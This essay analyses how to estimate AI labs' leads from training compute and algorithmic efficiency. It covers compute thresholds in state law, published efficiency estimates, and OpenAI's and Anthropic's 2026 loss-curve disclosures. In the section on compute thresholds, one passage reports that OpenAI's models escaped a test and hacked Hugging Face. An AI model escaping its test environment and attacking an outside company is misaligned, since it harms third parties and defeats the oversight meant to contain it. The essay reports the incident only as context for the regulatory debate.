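Even an exact figure for the final run understates the compute used to develop the model, because it leaves out the experiments, which usually use more than the final run does. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research because, as 机器之心 summarised the argument, developers need so much of it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning.

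Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in BF16 at 40% utilisation takes about 70 million H100-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, it would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending. Much of the other 98.6% went to serving customers, but the cost of the final run is still a poor measure of what the company spends on developing its models.

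Claims about cheap Chinese models often have this problem. Epoch AI thinks many claims about how little R1 cost are overstated, even though its own estimate of R1's training compute is low. A developer using 84,000 H100 equivalents for one run could perform 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks at 40% utilisation. But it would still need to know what to train and how, and working that out independently could take many times as much compute as the run.

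The lead ratio should use the final run, because effective compute measures what went into a particular model. The whole research budget is a better guide than the final run to who will have the better algorithms next year. If two rivals have equal final runs but very different budgets for experiments, a large gap may open between them later.

### Compute thresholds in law

The disclosure also matters to regulators, because some use training compute to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. The frontier laws in these states and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

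Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the training compute counted toward California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's figures also include post-training, so most of its 2026 models appear to fall below the threshold. The company could still be a frontier developer, because the California Department of Technology's definition covers any business that has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. Anthropic qualifies if Fable or Mythos took more than 10^26 FLOP.

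Kaplan also suggests, more worryingly for regulators, that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever doing a training run above 10^26, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research. The definition would not cover such a company.

Whether a model crosses the threshold can also depend on the developer's choice of number format, because California counts integer and floating-point operations alike. At 40% utilisation, 30,000 H100s perform about 0.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days of training in BF16 and about 1.9 × 10^26 in FP8. A regulator couldn't settle such a case from outside, since even estimates with Epoch AI's best label can be off by a factor of three.

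California's SB 53 didn't cover a serious incident in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). McCandlish blamed the gap on reliance on the compute threshold.

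Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the trade-off in a lower threshold, which would cover more models that are capable but also more that pose little danger. It is hard to estimate how many models would exceed 10^25 or 10^26. Epoch AI projected that tens to hundreds would exceed 10^26 by 2030. Another forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), counted models above each threshold, using Epoch AI's database as its main source. If public estimates of existing models' compute are too high, forecasts based on them probably are too.

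International agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters face a similar difficulty. backslashN worried that developers could soon train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of about three, a developer would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it. But an agreement that set its limit just below 3 × 10^26 FLOP to keep anyone from training such a model would no longer work.

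## Choosing a rate of progress in algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the other factor in the lead ratio, and analysts cannot measure it from satellite images or customs records. Its yearly rate of improvement is part of g, the growth factor that converts a ratio into months. Analysts also use this rate to convert a date into a ratio. For example, if a Chinese developer seems to be using the methods that American developers used a year ago, analysts estimate the American efficiency advantage as one year's progress at whatever rate they have chosen.

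Epoch AI's February essay collected the published estimates of algorithmic progress in pretraining, and their error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some of that spread is noise, but some of it exists because the researchers measured different things, so an analyst can do better than pick a number from the middle.

### The historical baseline

The usual starting point, about threefold a year, comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They didn't rerun old algorithms on modern hardware. They inferred the rate from published results, starting with a scaling law that other researchers had found in 2022:

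L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L₀ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The last two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data, and the remaining letters are constants that researchers fit to the results.

Ho and colleagues added time to this law. In their version, a model published t years after a reference date behaves as if it had N × e^(nt) parameters and D × e^(dt) tokens, so the same N and D give a lower loss each year. Because training compute is about 6ND, the compute needed to reach a given loss falls by a factor of e^(n+d) a year and halves every ln(2)/(n+d) years.

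"Algorithmic progress in language models" collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023. It used the about 231 models with a known publication date, parameter count, amount of training data, and loss on at least one of three standard collections of text. It tested about 90 versions of an equation relating loss to the other three quantities, checking how well each version predicted models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute required to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

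A halving time of h months equals a yearly gain of 2^(12/h), so the central estimate is 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Compounding widens the interval. Over three years, the central estimate is a gain of about 20-fold, and the interval runs from about 6-fold to about 250-fold.

Even this interval is valid only if the equation has the right form. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best versions of the equation, the halving time hardly changed, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, equivalent to yearly progress of 1.6-fold to 256-fold. Epoch AI lists a later calculation with updated data that gives a yearly range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

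The economist Parker Whitfill raised a more basic objection, which is that the equation assumes all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. If the developers with the largest runs also tend to have the best algorithms, the fit can attribute gains to the wrong cause. According to Epoch AI's essay, whose author also worked on the 2024 study, correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. The assumption is a particular problem when estimating a lead, because the analyst wants to know how much two developers' algorithms differ on the same date.

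### Test scores instead of loss

Loss on old collections of text is a poor guide to what people now use models for. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. They combined 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability score for each model, the same approach that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

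score = k × ln(C) + b

where C is training compute, k is how much the score rises with compute under fixed algorithms, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Finding k required models of different sizes that shared the same algorithms and data. Only three such families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency was e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

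Because k is a divisor inside an exponential, a modest error in it does a lot of damage. The three families gave these results:

| Family used to find k | k | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7–50 |

Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, which left them with a range of 1 to 50, where a gain of 1 means no progress. They also followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable models, and estimated a gain of about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

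### How quickly others can repeat a result

Aaron Scher found a much faster rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher picked a level of capability on an index of ten benchmarks and listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had. Scher then fitted a line through those models on a logarithmic scale to estimate how fast the required compute fell, and repeated this for other levels, using models from 2023 to 2025. The required compute fell about 60-fold a year on average, using weights Scher chose by judgement, and the median was 16-fold.

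Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show that such rates are at least possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, was trained with about a tenth of the compute, and scored higher on tests. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold in a year.

But the individual lines are very noisy. One falls by a factor of 30,000 a year and another by only about two. Epoch AI's essay gives an example of how this happens. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. As a yearly rate, that is a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. The method recorded a difference in efficiency between the two companies as if it were progress made in that month.

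One critic argued that this problem explained Scher's whole result. Some of the lines started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, and many people believe that their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Almost any later model of similar ability would then look like a breakthrough. When Scher reran the analysis without either model, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic conceded the point.

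The critic still expected the method to overstate progress, because developers may tune later models more closely to the benchmarks and because reasoning models use more computation on each answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. Even so, the critic's forecast was close to Scher's. Scher forecast that within a year a developer would need 20 times less compute to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200, and the critic forecast about 13 times less. The median of Scher's data seems a better figure to use than the headline 60, because a few unusual models have little effect on it.

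### Frontier rate and catch-up rate

The frontier rate is the yearly efficiency gain of the leading developers. The catch-up rate is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability. Scher set out to measure the catch-up rate. The sixfold figure from Ho and colleagues is closer to a frontier rate, because they tracked the most capable models and tried to exclude models trained on the outputs of larger ones.

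Catching up is probably faster than leading, because a follower knows that the result is possible, may learn how the leader achieved it, and can use existing models to produce training data. A leader trying something new has none of these advantages.

An estimate of the lead in months should use the frontier rate, because g measures how fast the frontier is moving. Suppose the lead ratio is 10 and physical compute grows fourfold a year. At a frontier rate of 6, g is 24 and the lead is 8.7 months. An analyst who used Scher's 60 would get a g of 240 and a lead of 5 months, because that rate reflects how fast followers imitate existing methods. The frontier rate is also the right one for converting a follower's lag in methods into an efficiency ratio.

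The catch-up rate answers a question that governments may care about more, namely how long it will be before a rival can train a model as good as one that already exists. Take a follower that can afford only a tenth of the compute in the leader's best run, and suppose its budget never grows. It must wait for the required compute to fall tenfold:

| Catch-up rate (yearly fall in required compute) | Months until the follower can match the model |
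|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 |
| 10-fold | 12 |
| 20-fold | 9 |
| 60-fold | 7 |

These waits don't show whether the gap will close, because the leader will have trained better models in the meantime. The lead could be long and stable even if the waits are short. But short waits do mean that the leader can't keep any particular capability to itself for long, which matters if the capability is dangerous.

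### Gains that grow with the size of the run

All these estimates apply a single yearly rate of progress to training runs of every size. This gives strange results over long periods. At 10-fold a year, algorithms would have improved about a million-fold in the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which Epoch AI's essay describes as hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. Extrapolating the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues gives a gain of 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold.

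Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing gains by replacing components of a small language model with older ones and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold. Adding generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

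They then trained models of different sizes and found that the advantage of the Transformer kept growing. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the two curves to the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and reconstructed the total gain like this:

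| Change | Gain at about 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better division of compute between parameters and data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The second row also depends on scale. In 2020, researchers recommended spending most of any extra compute on more parameters, but in 2022 others found that developers should increase parameters and data equally. The two recommendations produce almost the same model at small scales and increasingly different models as the compute budget grows. Together, the first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

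Much of the apparently steady progress may therefore come from two old discoveries whose benefits grew as developers trained larger models. The measured rate also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers with no further improvements to the algorithm. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

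The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP and the total depends on the curves staying straight for another five orders of magnitude. The study also didn't test data quality experimentally, and it left out post-training and everything after 2023. I trust the direction of the result much more than the figure of 3,360.

That direction matters for rivals of unequal size. In Davidson's invented example, the same 2026 algorithms save a factor of 3.3 in a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP but only 2.5 in a run of 10^25. Suppose an American company does the larger run, and a Chinese company that has copied all its methods does the smaller one. The physical ratio is 3, but the lead ratio in 2025 terms is 3 × 3.3 / 2.5, or about 4. At g = 10, also in 2025 terms, the Chinese company is 7.2 months behind, instead of the 5.7 months implied by physical compute alone.

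Both figures are correct, but 3.3 describes a year in which the company also tripled its compute, while 2.5 describes what the new algorithms would have achieved without the extra compute. Davidson guesses that AI companies calculate their gains in the way that gives 3.3, but measure every few months, so growth in compute inflates the figure only a little. It inflates the figures in historical studies more, because training runs grew about a million-fold over the decade they cover. A lead estimate should use the same reference algorithm for R and g, and allow for the smaller rival getting less from shared methods.

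The smaller rival may also find it harder to invent such methods. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago reported that the largest past advances had taken large amounts of compute to develop and validate. An improvement that looks worthless in a small experiment is also easy to discard. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* counts scale dependence as weak evidence that past rates of progress are a bad guide to future ones.

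### Data, post-training and what developers report

Epoch AI's essay credits better data with much of the gain. This data includes text that companies pay experts to write and text that other models generate. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes gives a rough breakdown of the gain in one case. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and in 2026 a small open project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from software tuned to the chips. Excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or a little under twofold a year. These are guesses, and the model is tiny by current standards, so progress at the frontier could still be faster.

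Byrnes also warns about counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company reaches 60% utilisation, buys more chips, falls to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then gets back to 60% with better software. Its engineers could reasonably call that a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. But an outside analyst who multiplies the larger number of chips by 60% utilisation has already counted that gain in physical compute. The same thing can happen when a company learns to train with 8-bit numbers. The analyst therefore has to know whether a developer's efficiency figure includes such gains before using it.

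Post-training also makes the rate harder to estimate. The 2024 study covered only pretraining. The two later estimates use the scores of finished models, which reflect some of the benefit of post-training, but their compute figures mostly cover pretraining. Any extra compute that a developer puts into reinforcement learning therefore looks like an efficiency gain. There is too little public data on post-training compute to correct for this.

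| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Includes post-training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | None given | No |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 (95%) | No |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1–50 | In part |
| MIRI (Scher's forecast, catch-up) | 20-fold | 2–200 (80%) | In part |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2–50 (80%) | Yes |

The main public figure for post-training alone is an informal estimate of a threefold gain per year, from one of Anthropic's policy documents. Multiplying that by the historical threefold gain per year for pretraining gives ninefold, close to Epoch AI's best guess. I wouldn't make much of the agreement, since the post-training estimate was published without any reasoning to support it.

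Developers know far more about their own gains than outsiders do, but they have published few numbers. Amodei guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year, up from the 1.68-fold his team had estimated in 2020. Byrnes doubts the newer figure, partly because it would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years of work on Transformers. Davidson has heard rumours of tenfold a year.

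To calculate an efficiency rate from the loss curves that Pachocki and Kaplan published in late 2026, an outsider would also need each model's training compute and the scaling curve of the older algorithms. Still, the curves make the historical rates look out of date, given the recent acceleration that Cotra and Denain examined.

Better data on the rate of efficiency progress would improve estimates of whether AI-driven research could accelerate itself, as well as estimates of a lead. In GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which models that acceleration, this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer, more than any other quantity.

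### How much the choice changes the lead

Epoch AI's estimate of 10-fold, with a range of 2 to 50, is probably the most sensible choice for the frontier rate in 2026. It is the only estimate here meant to cover all of training, and its range is wide enough to include most of the others. The historical estimate of 2.7 is better for comparing two pretraining runs from before 2024.

How much error this uncertainty adds to the estimated lead depends on what the analyst knows about the rival's algorithms. In the table below, the leader has five times the follower's physical compute, and physical compute at the frontier grows fourfold a year. In each row, the follower's methods trail the leader's by a given number of months. The entries are the resulting leads in months, ignoring scale dependence.

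| Follower's lag in methods | Frontier rate of 2 | Frontier rate of 10 | Frontier rate of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 11.3 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| 12 months | 13.3 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| 24 months | 17.3 | 20.2 | 21.4 |

If the follower's methods are a year old, the choice of rate hardly matters. A higher rate makes the efficiency gap bigger, but it also makes the frontier cover that gap sooner, and the two effects nearly cancel. The lead is a weighted average of the 14 months that physical compute takes to grow fivefold and the follower's lag in methods. A higher rate puts more weight on the lag in methods, but in this case both delays are about a year, so the average stays about a year too.

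If the follower has the same methods as the leader, the assumed rate of progress doesn't cancel out, and the estimated lead varies from under four months to over nine. The same is true when the analyst knows the efficiency gap as a factor, say from testing two published algorithms side by side, instead of as a lag in months.

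## Inferring efficiency gains that developers keep secret

Analysts rarely know how far a follower's methods trail the leader's, because the leading developers keep most of their recent methods secret. Analysts can try to infer efficiency gains from how well a company's models perform, but this can't separate better algorithms from more compute.

### One observation, two unknowns

Suppose that performance depends only on effective compute, and that the analyst has a reliable scaling curve for converting a test score into E. Since E = C × A, the score gives only the product of physical compute and efficiency. To get A, the analyst has to divide by C:

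A = E / C

Outsiders can't distinguish a company with a secret method that halves its compute needs from one that has twice as many chips as anyone realised. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More test scores don't help, because each one measures only compute multiplied by efficiency.

If the reference algorithms would need 10^27 FLOP to match a model that outsiders believe was trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, they will estimate A, the relative efficiency of the developer's algorithms, at 2.5. If the developer actually used a quarter of that compute, A is 10. After a disclosure by Anthropic, Nesov cut the compute estimate for its Opus 4 models to a quarter. This raised the implied efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms fourfold, since the models' performance had not changed.

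A correction of this kind shouldn't change the estimated lead. If the follower's effective compute is 10^26, R is 10 before and after the revision. But an analyst who took A from a general trend might correct C without changing A. R would then drop to 2.5, and at g = 10 the estimated lead would shrink from 12 months to less than 5.

If an analyst calculates A by dividing performance by C, overestimating C leads them to underestimate A by the same factor, and the two errors cancel in the product. Treating the errors as independent would make the error bars on the product too wide.

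How R divides between compute and methods still affects how long the lead will last. A follower can learn a method quickly, sometimes from a single conversation, but it can't get a data centre that way. Suppose R = 10 consists of 2.5 times the compute and a secret fourfold efficiency gain. If the follower learns the secret and trains a new model with it, R falls to 2.5. If the whole tenfold ratio came from compute, a leak of this kind couldn't reduce it.

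### OpenAI's loss figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released some of the information that outsiders usually lack. Pachocki's log-perplexity figures cover base models (after pretraining but before post-training) going back to GPT-3.5, all of which OpenAI had tested on the same held-out code from its own codebase. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

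To calculate log-perplexity, a tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token in the test text, then averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Cotra and Denain found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which means that the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year and then by about 17% a year.

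Cotra and Denain work at METR, which measures what AI models can do. Their sevenfold change in slope depends on how they fitted lines to the data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though they were released almost three years apart. The improvement started with GPT-5.3 and continued through GPT-6.2.

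Outsiders saw these figures about nine months after the break. At the new rate, the loss had fallen by about 0.12 by then, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Anyone estimating OpenAI's effective compute that summer did so without knowing this.

### From loss to effective compute

Even with the figures, an outsider can't say how much effective compute OpenAI gained. That would take a scaling law, which in a simplified form is

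L = L₀ + K / E^γ

where L is the loss and L₀ its floor, as in the law that Ho and colleagues used, and K and γ are constants. OpenAI hasn't published any of the three constants for this test. Suppose γ is 0.15, an invented but plausible value. If OpenAI's loss in February was 0.4 above the floor, a fall of 0.12 would mean that effective compute had grown about tenfold. If it was 0.8 above the floor, the same fall would mean growth of only about threefold.

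The law does allow a rough inference that, if its constants stay the same, the loss can fall seven times as fast only if the logarithm of effective compute grows at least seven times as fast. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing tenfold a year before the break, it would have had to grow at least ten-million-fold a year afterwards. Even with METR's lowest figure, a fourfold change in slope, it would have had to grow at least ten-thousand-fold a year.

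Neither the chip counts nor the efficiency estimates support such growth. It's much more plausible that growth was slow before February. If effective compute has grown tenfold a year since then, a sevenfold change in slope implies that it previously grew at most 1.4-fold a year. The other possibility is that the test exaggerates the change.

### What could explain the break

OpenAI may simply have started doing much larger runs. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. By then it had far more compute than its previous models had used, so it could increase the size of its runs several times in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud, a model from about March 2026, and GPT-6.2. Outsiders estimate that a very large run takes three to four months, so OpenAI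 had time for a few overlapping ones.

Better algorithms may have arrived at the same time. According to gw, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described Spud as the result of two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw considers this combination of delayed research and spare compute the default explanation, and thinks Cotra and Denain were wrong to leave it out. This explanation fits the slow earlier growth implied by the scaling law. If it is right, the break was partly a one-time catch-up, and an analyst who assumed the new rate would continue would overestimate g and underestimate leads in months.

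Secret efficiency gains may also come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public training recipe and one public data collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better training recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

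Together they come to a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 per year, which is near the bottom of the range of published efficiency estimates. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare. They add that many improvements to the model recipe made larger runs possible, a benefit that a comparison at a fixed small budget doesn't measure. So data is a serious candidate explanation, but the experiment can't show what happened at OpenAI in 2026.

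Finally, the test may be misleading. Developers have been training their models more heavily on code, so loss on code could fall faster than loss on other text, as the philosopher Toby Ord objected. OpenAI also admitted that it had little held-out data. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov checked Ord's objection by measuring the loss of 19 models with downloadable weights (the trained parameters) on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection. The three measures were strongly correlated, and the choice between them made little difference to the analysis. That counts against Ord's explanation, though OpenAI's codebase is a much narrower test than code in general.

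A change of tokenizer could also distort the curve. Suppose a model's errors on a passage add up to 60. If its tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens, the loss is 0.60 per token, but if it splits the passage into 80, the loss is 0.75. That difference is about as large as a year of progress at OpenAI's pace since February, even though the model predicts the text equally well. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for its switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually needs fewer tokens, so an uncorrected switch would have hidden some of the progress made before 2026 and made the later acceleration look larger.

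OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing a few more numbers. Raschka wanted to see the same graph with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs. To separate the effects of data and algorithms, OpenAI would have to train models with its old recipe on its new data, though fairly small models would do. A second test on text other than code, with the loss given per character instead of per token, would resolve most of the doubts about the test.

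Even much better access might not settle the question. METR examined internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. After allowing for that extra compute, Tadepalli put the share due to AI below half. This is the same problem as separating C from A, but for the inputs to research instead of the inputs to a model.

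### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss on 4 December 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. If so, the sharp break in OpenAI's curve reflects that company's own history more than a sudden change across the industry.

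Plotting the two curves on one graph would not show which company is ahead, because the companies used different test data. Some text is easier to predict, so a lower loss may only mean an easier test. The tokenizers and the floor L₀ may also differ, so even equal falls in loss need not represent equal growth in effective compute.

For a fair comparison, both companies would have to test their models on the same text, which neither had trained on, and adjust for their tokenizers. Ivanov did this for the open-weight models, using text newer than any of their training data. Outsiders can't do the same for closed American models. The developers would have to run the test themselves, and even then it would compare only pretraining.

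### Signals visible from outside

Most developers publish no loss curves, so analysts fall back on indirect signals.

| Signal | What it can reveal | When it appears | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Rough cost of running the model, and so its active parameters | At release | The company may accept losses, charge a large margin or use its chips poorly |
| Serving speed | Rough number of active parameters | At release | Faster chips or better serving software make a large model look small |
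| Published papers | A specific method and its gain in the reported tests | Months or years late, if ever | Companies choose what to publish, and the gain may differ at full scale |
| Staff moves | Which company may now know a rival's methods | Within weeks or months | Outsiders don't know what the person knew or can use |
| Job advertisements | What a company plans to work on | Often before the work starts | Hiring for a project is no evidence that it will succeed |
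| Performance of models of known size | Efficiency, if the amount of training data is also known | At release | The developer may have tuned the model to the tests or trained it on a rival's outputs |

Analysts estimate efficiency as the part of performance that compute can't explain, so every error in their other estimates carries over into the efficiency estimate.

OpenAI's mini models illustrate the difficulty. Based on their speed, Epoch AI thinks they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. Yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time in head-to-head comparisons, although the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, particularly those that require a lot of factual knowledge. OpenAI made the mini models by distillation, training them on the outputs of larger models, but an outsider who didn't know this might credit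 their performance to a secret algorithm.

Papers and staff moves are more direct evidence about methods, but they rarely show how large the efficiency gains are. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for a rival might bring a method that triples compute efficiency, or one that the rival already had. Such evidence is better for judging how quickly secrets spread than for estimating how much any of them improves efficiency.

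### Only a secret the rival lacks changes the lead

Shared gains cancel out of the lead ratio even when they are secret. If both companies have secretly made the same threefold improvement, outsiders will underestimate A for each by a factor of three and still get the right R. If only the leader has it, R is three times as large as outsiders think, which at g = 10 makes the lead 5.7 months longer than they estimate. If the leader has a secret worth a factor of three and the follower has a different one worth two, outsiders underestimate R by a factor of only 1.5, or about two months.

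Secret efficiency gains by a follower would shorten the lead, and there are reasons to expect some. A company with little compute has more to gain from using it well. It can also take risks with unusual designs, because it loses less when a run fails. DeepSeek developed several notable methods under these conditions.

Epoch AI expects the companies with the most compute to find more efficiency gains, since they can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Google and OpenAI, which both have plenty of compute, produced the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. This suggests that the unknown ratio between the leader's efficiency and a follower's is more likely to favour the leader, though one surprising method from a follower would be enough to make the estimate wrong.

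### How fast methods spread

Reasoning models are the best-known case of imitation. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI reports that several developers followed within months, and repeats a rumour that Anthropic had the method working about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so these intervals understate how long it had the method to itself.

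A company that copies a technique may not get its full benefit until much later. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a forum thread still active in late 2026, compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research, but nostalgebraist suspects it came from large-scale reasoning training, whose gains arrived a year late. If that and the rumour are both true, Anthropic learned the technique in two weeks but needed another year to get its full benefit.

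In a case from biology that involved less money, Google DeepMind announced its protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 long before it published the details. A small academic team knew only the general design, but within seven months it had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2. Knowing that a result is possible, and roughly how it was achieved, seems to help other teams a great deal in reproducing it.

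A follower might also rediscover a method without any leak, if it has enough compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett added up the compute used for the experiments in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware. The original Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics.

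A researcher limited to the compute used to train GPT-2 could have developed about half of the innovations. The share is also about half for a researcher limited to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. The compute used for the more demanding innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year, but even if that growth continues, the typical one in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, and China has the equivalent of millions.

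This conclusion is probably too strong. Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the papers, which leaves out failed attempts and most of the later work showing that the methods still worked in large models. The catalogue also omits methods that closed companies kept secret. Those methods may have taken much more compute to discover, which could be one reason others haven't found them.

Methods that work better in larger runs are especially hard to rediscover with little compute. In an invented example from Davidson, a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by 10% at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of four at 10^25, so a follower who heard a rumour about the design and tested it in a small run might drop the idea. The leader's compute therefore helps protect its secrets, even simple ones.

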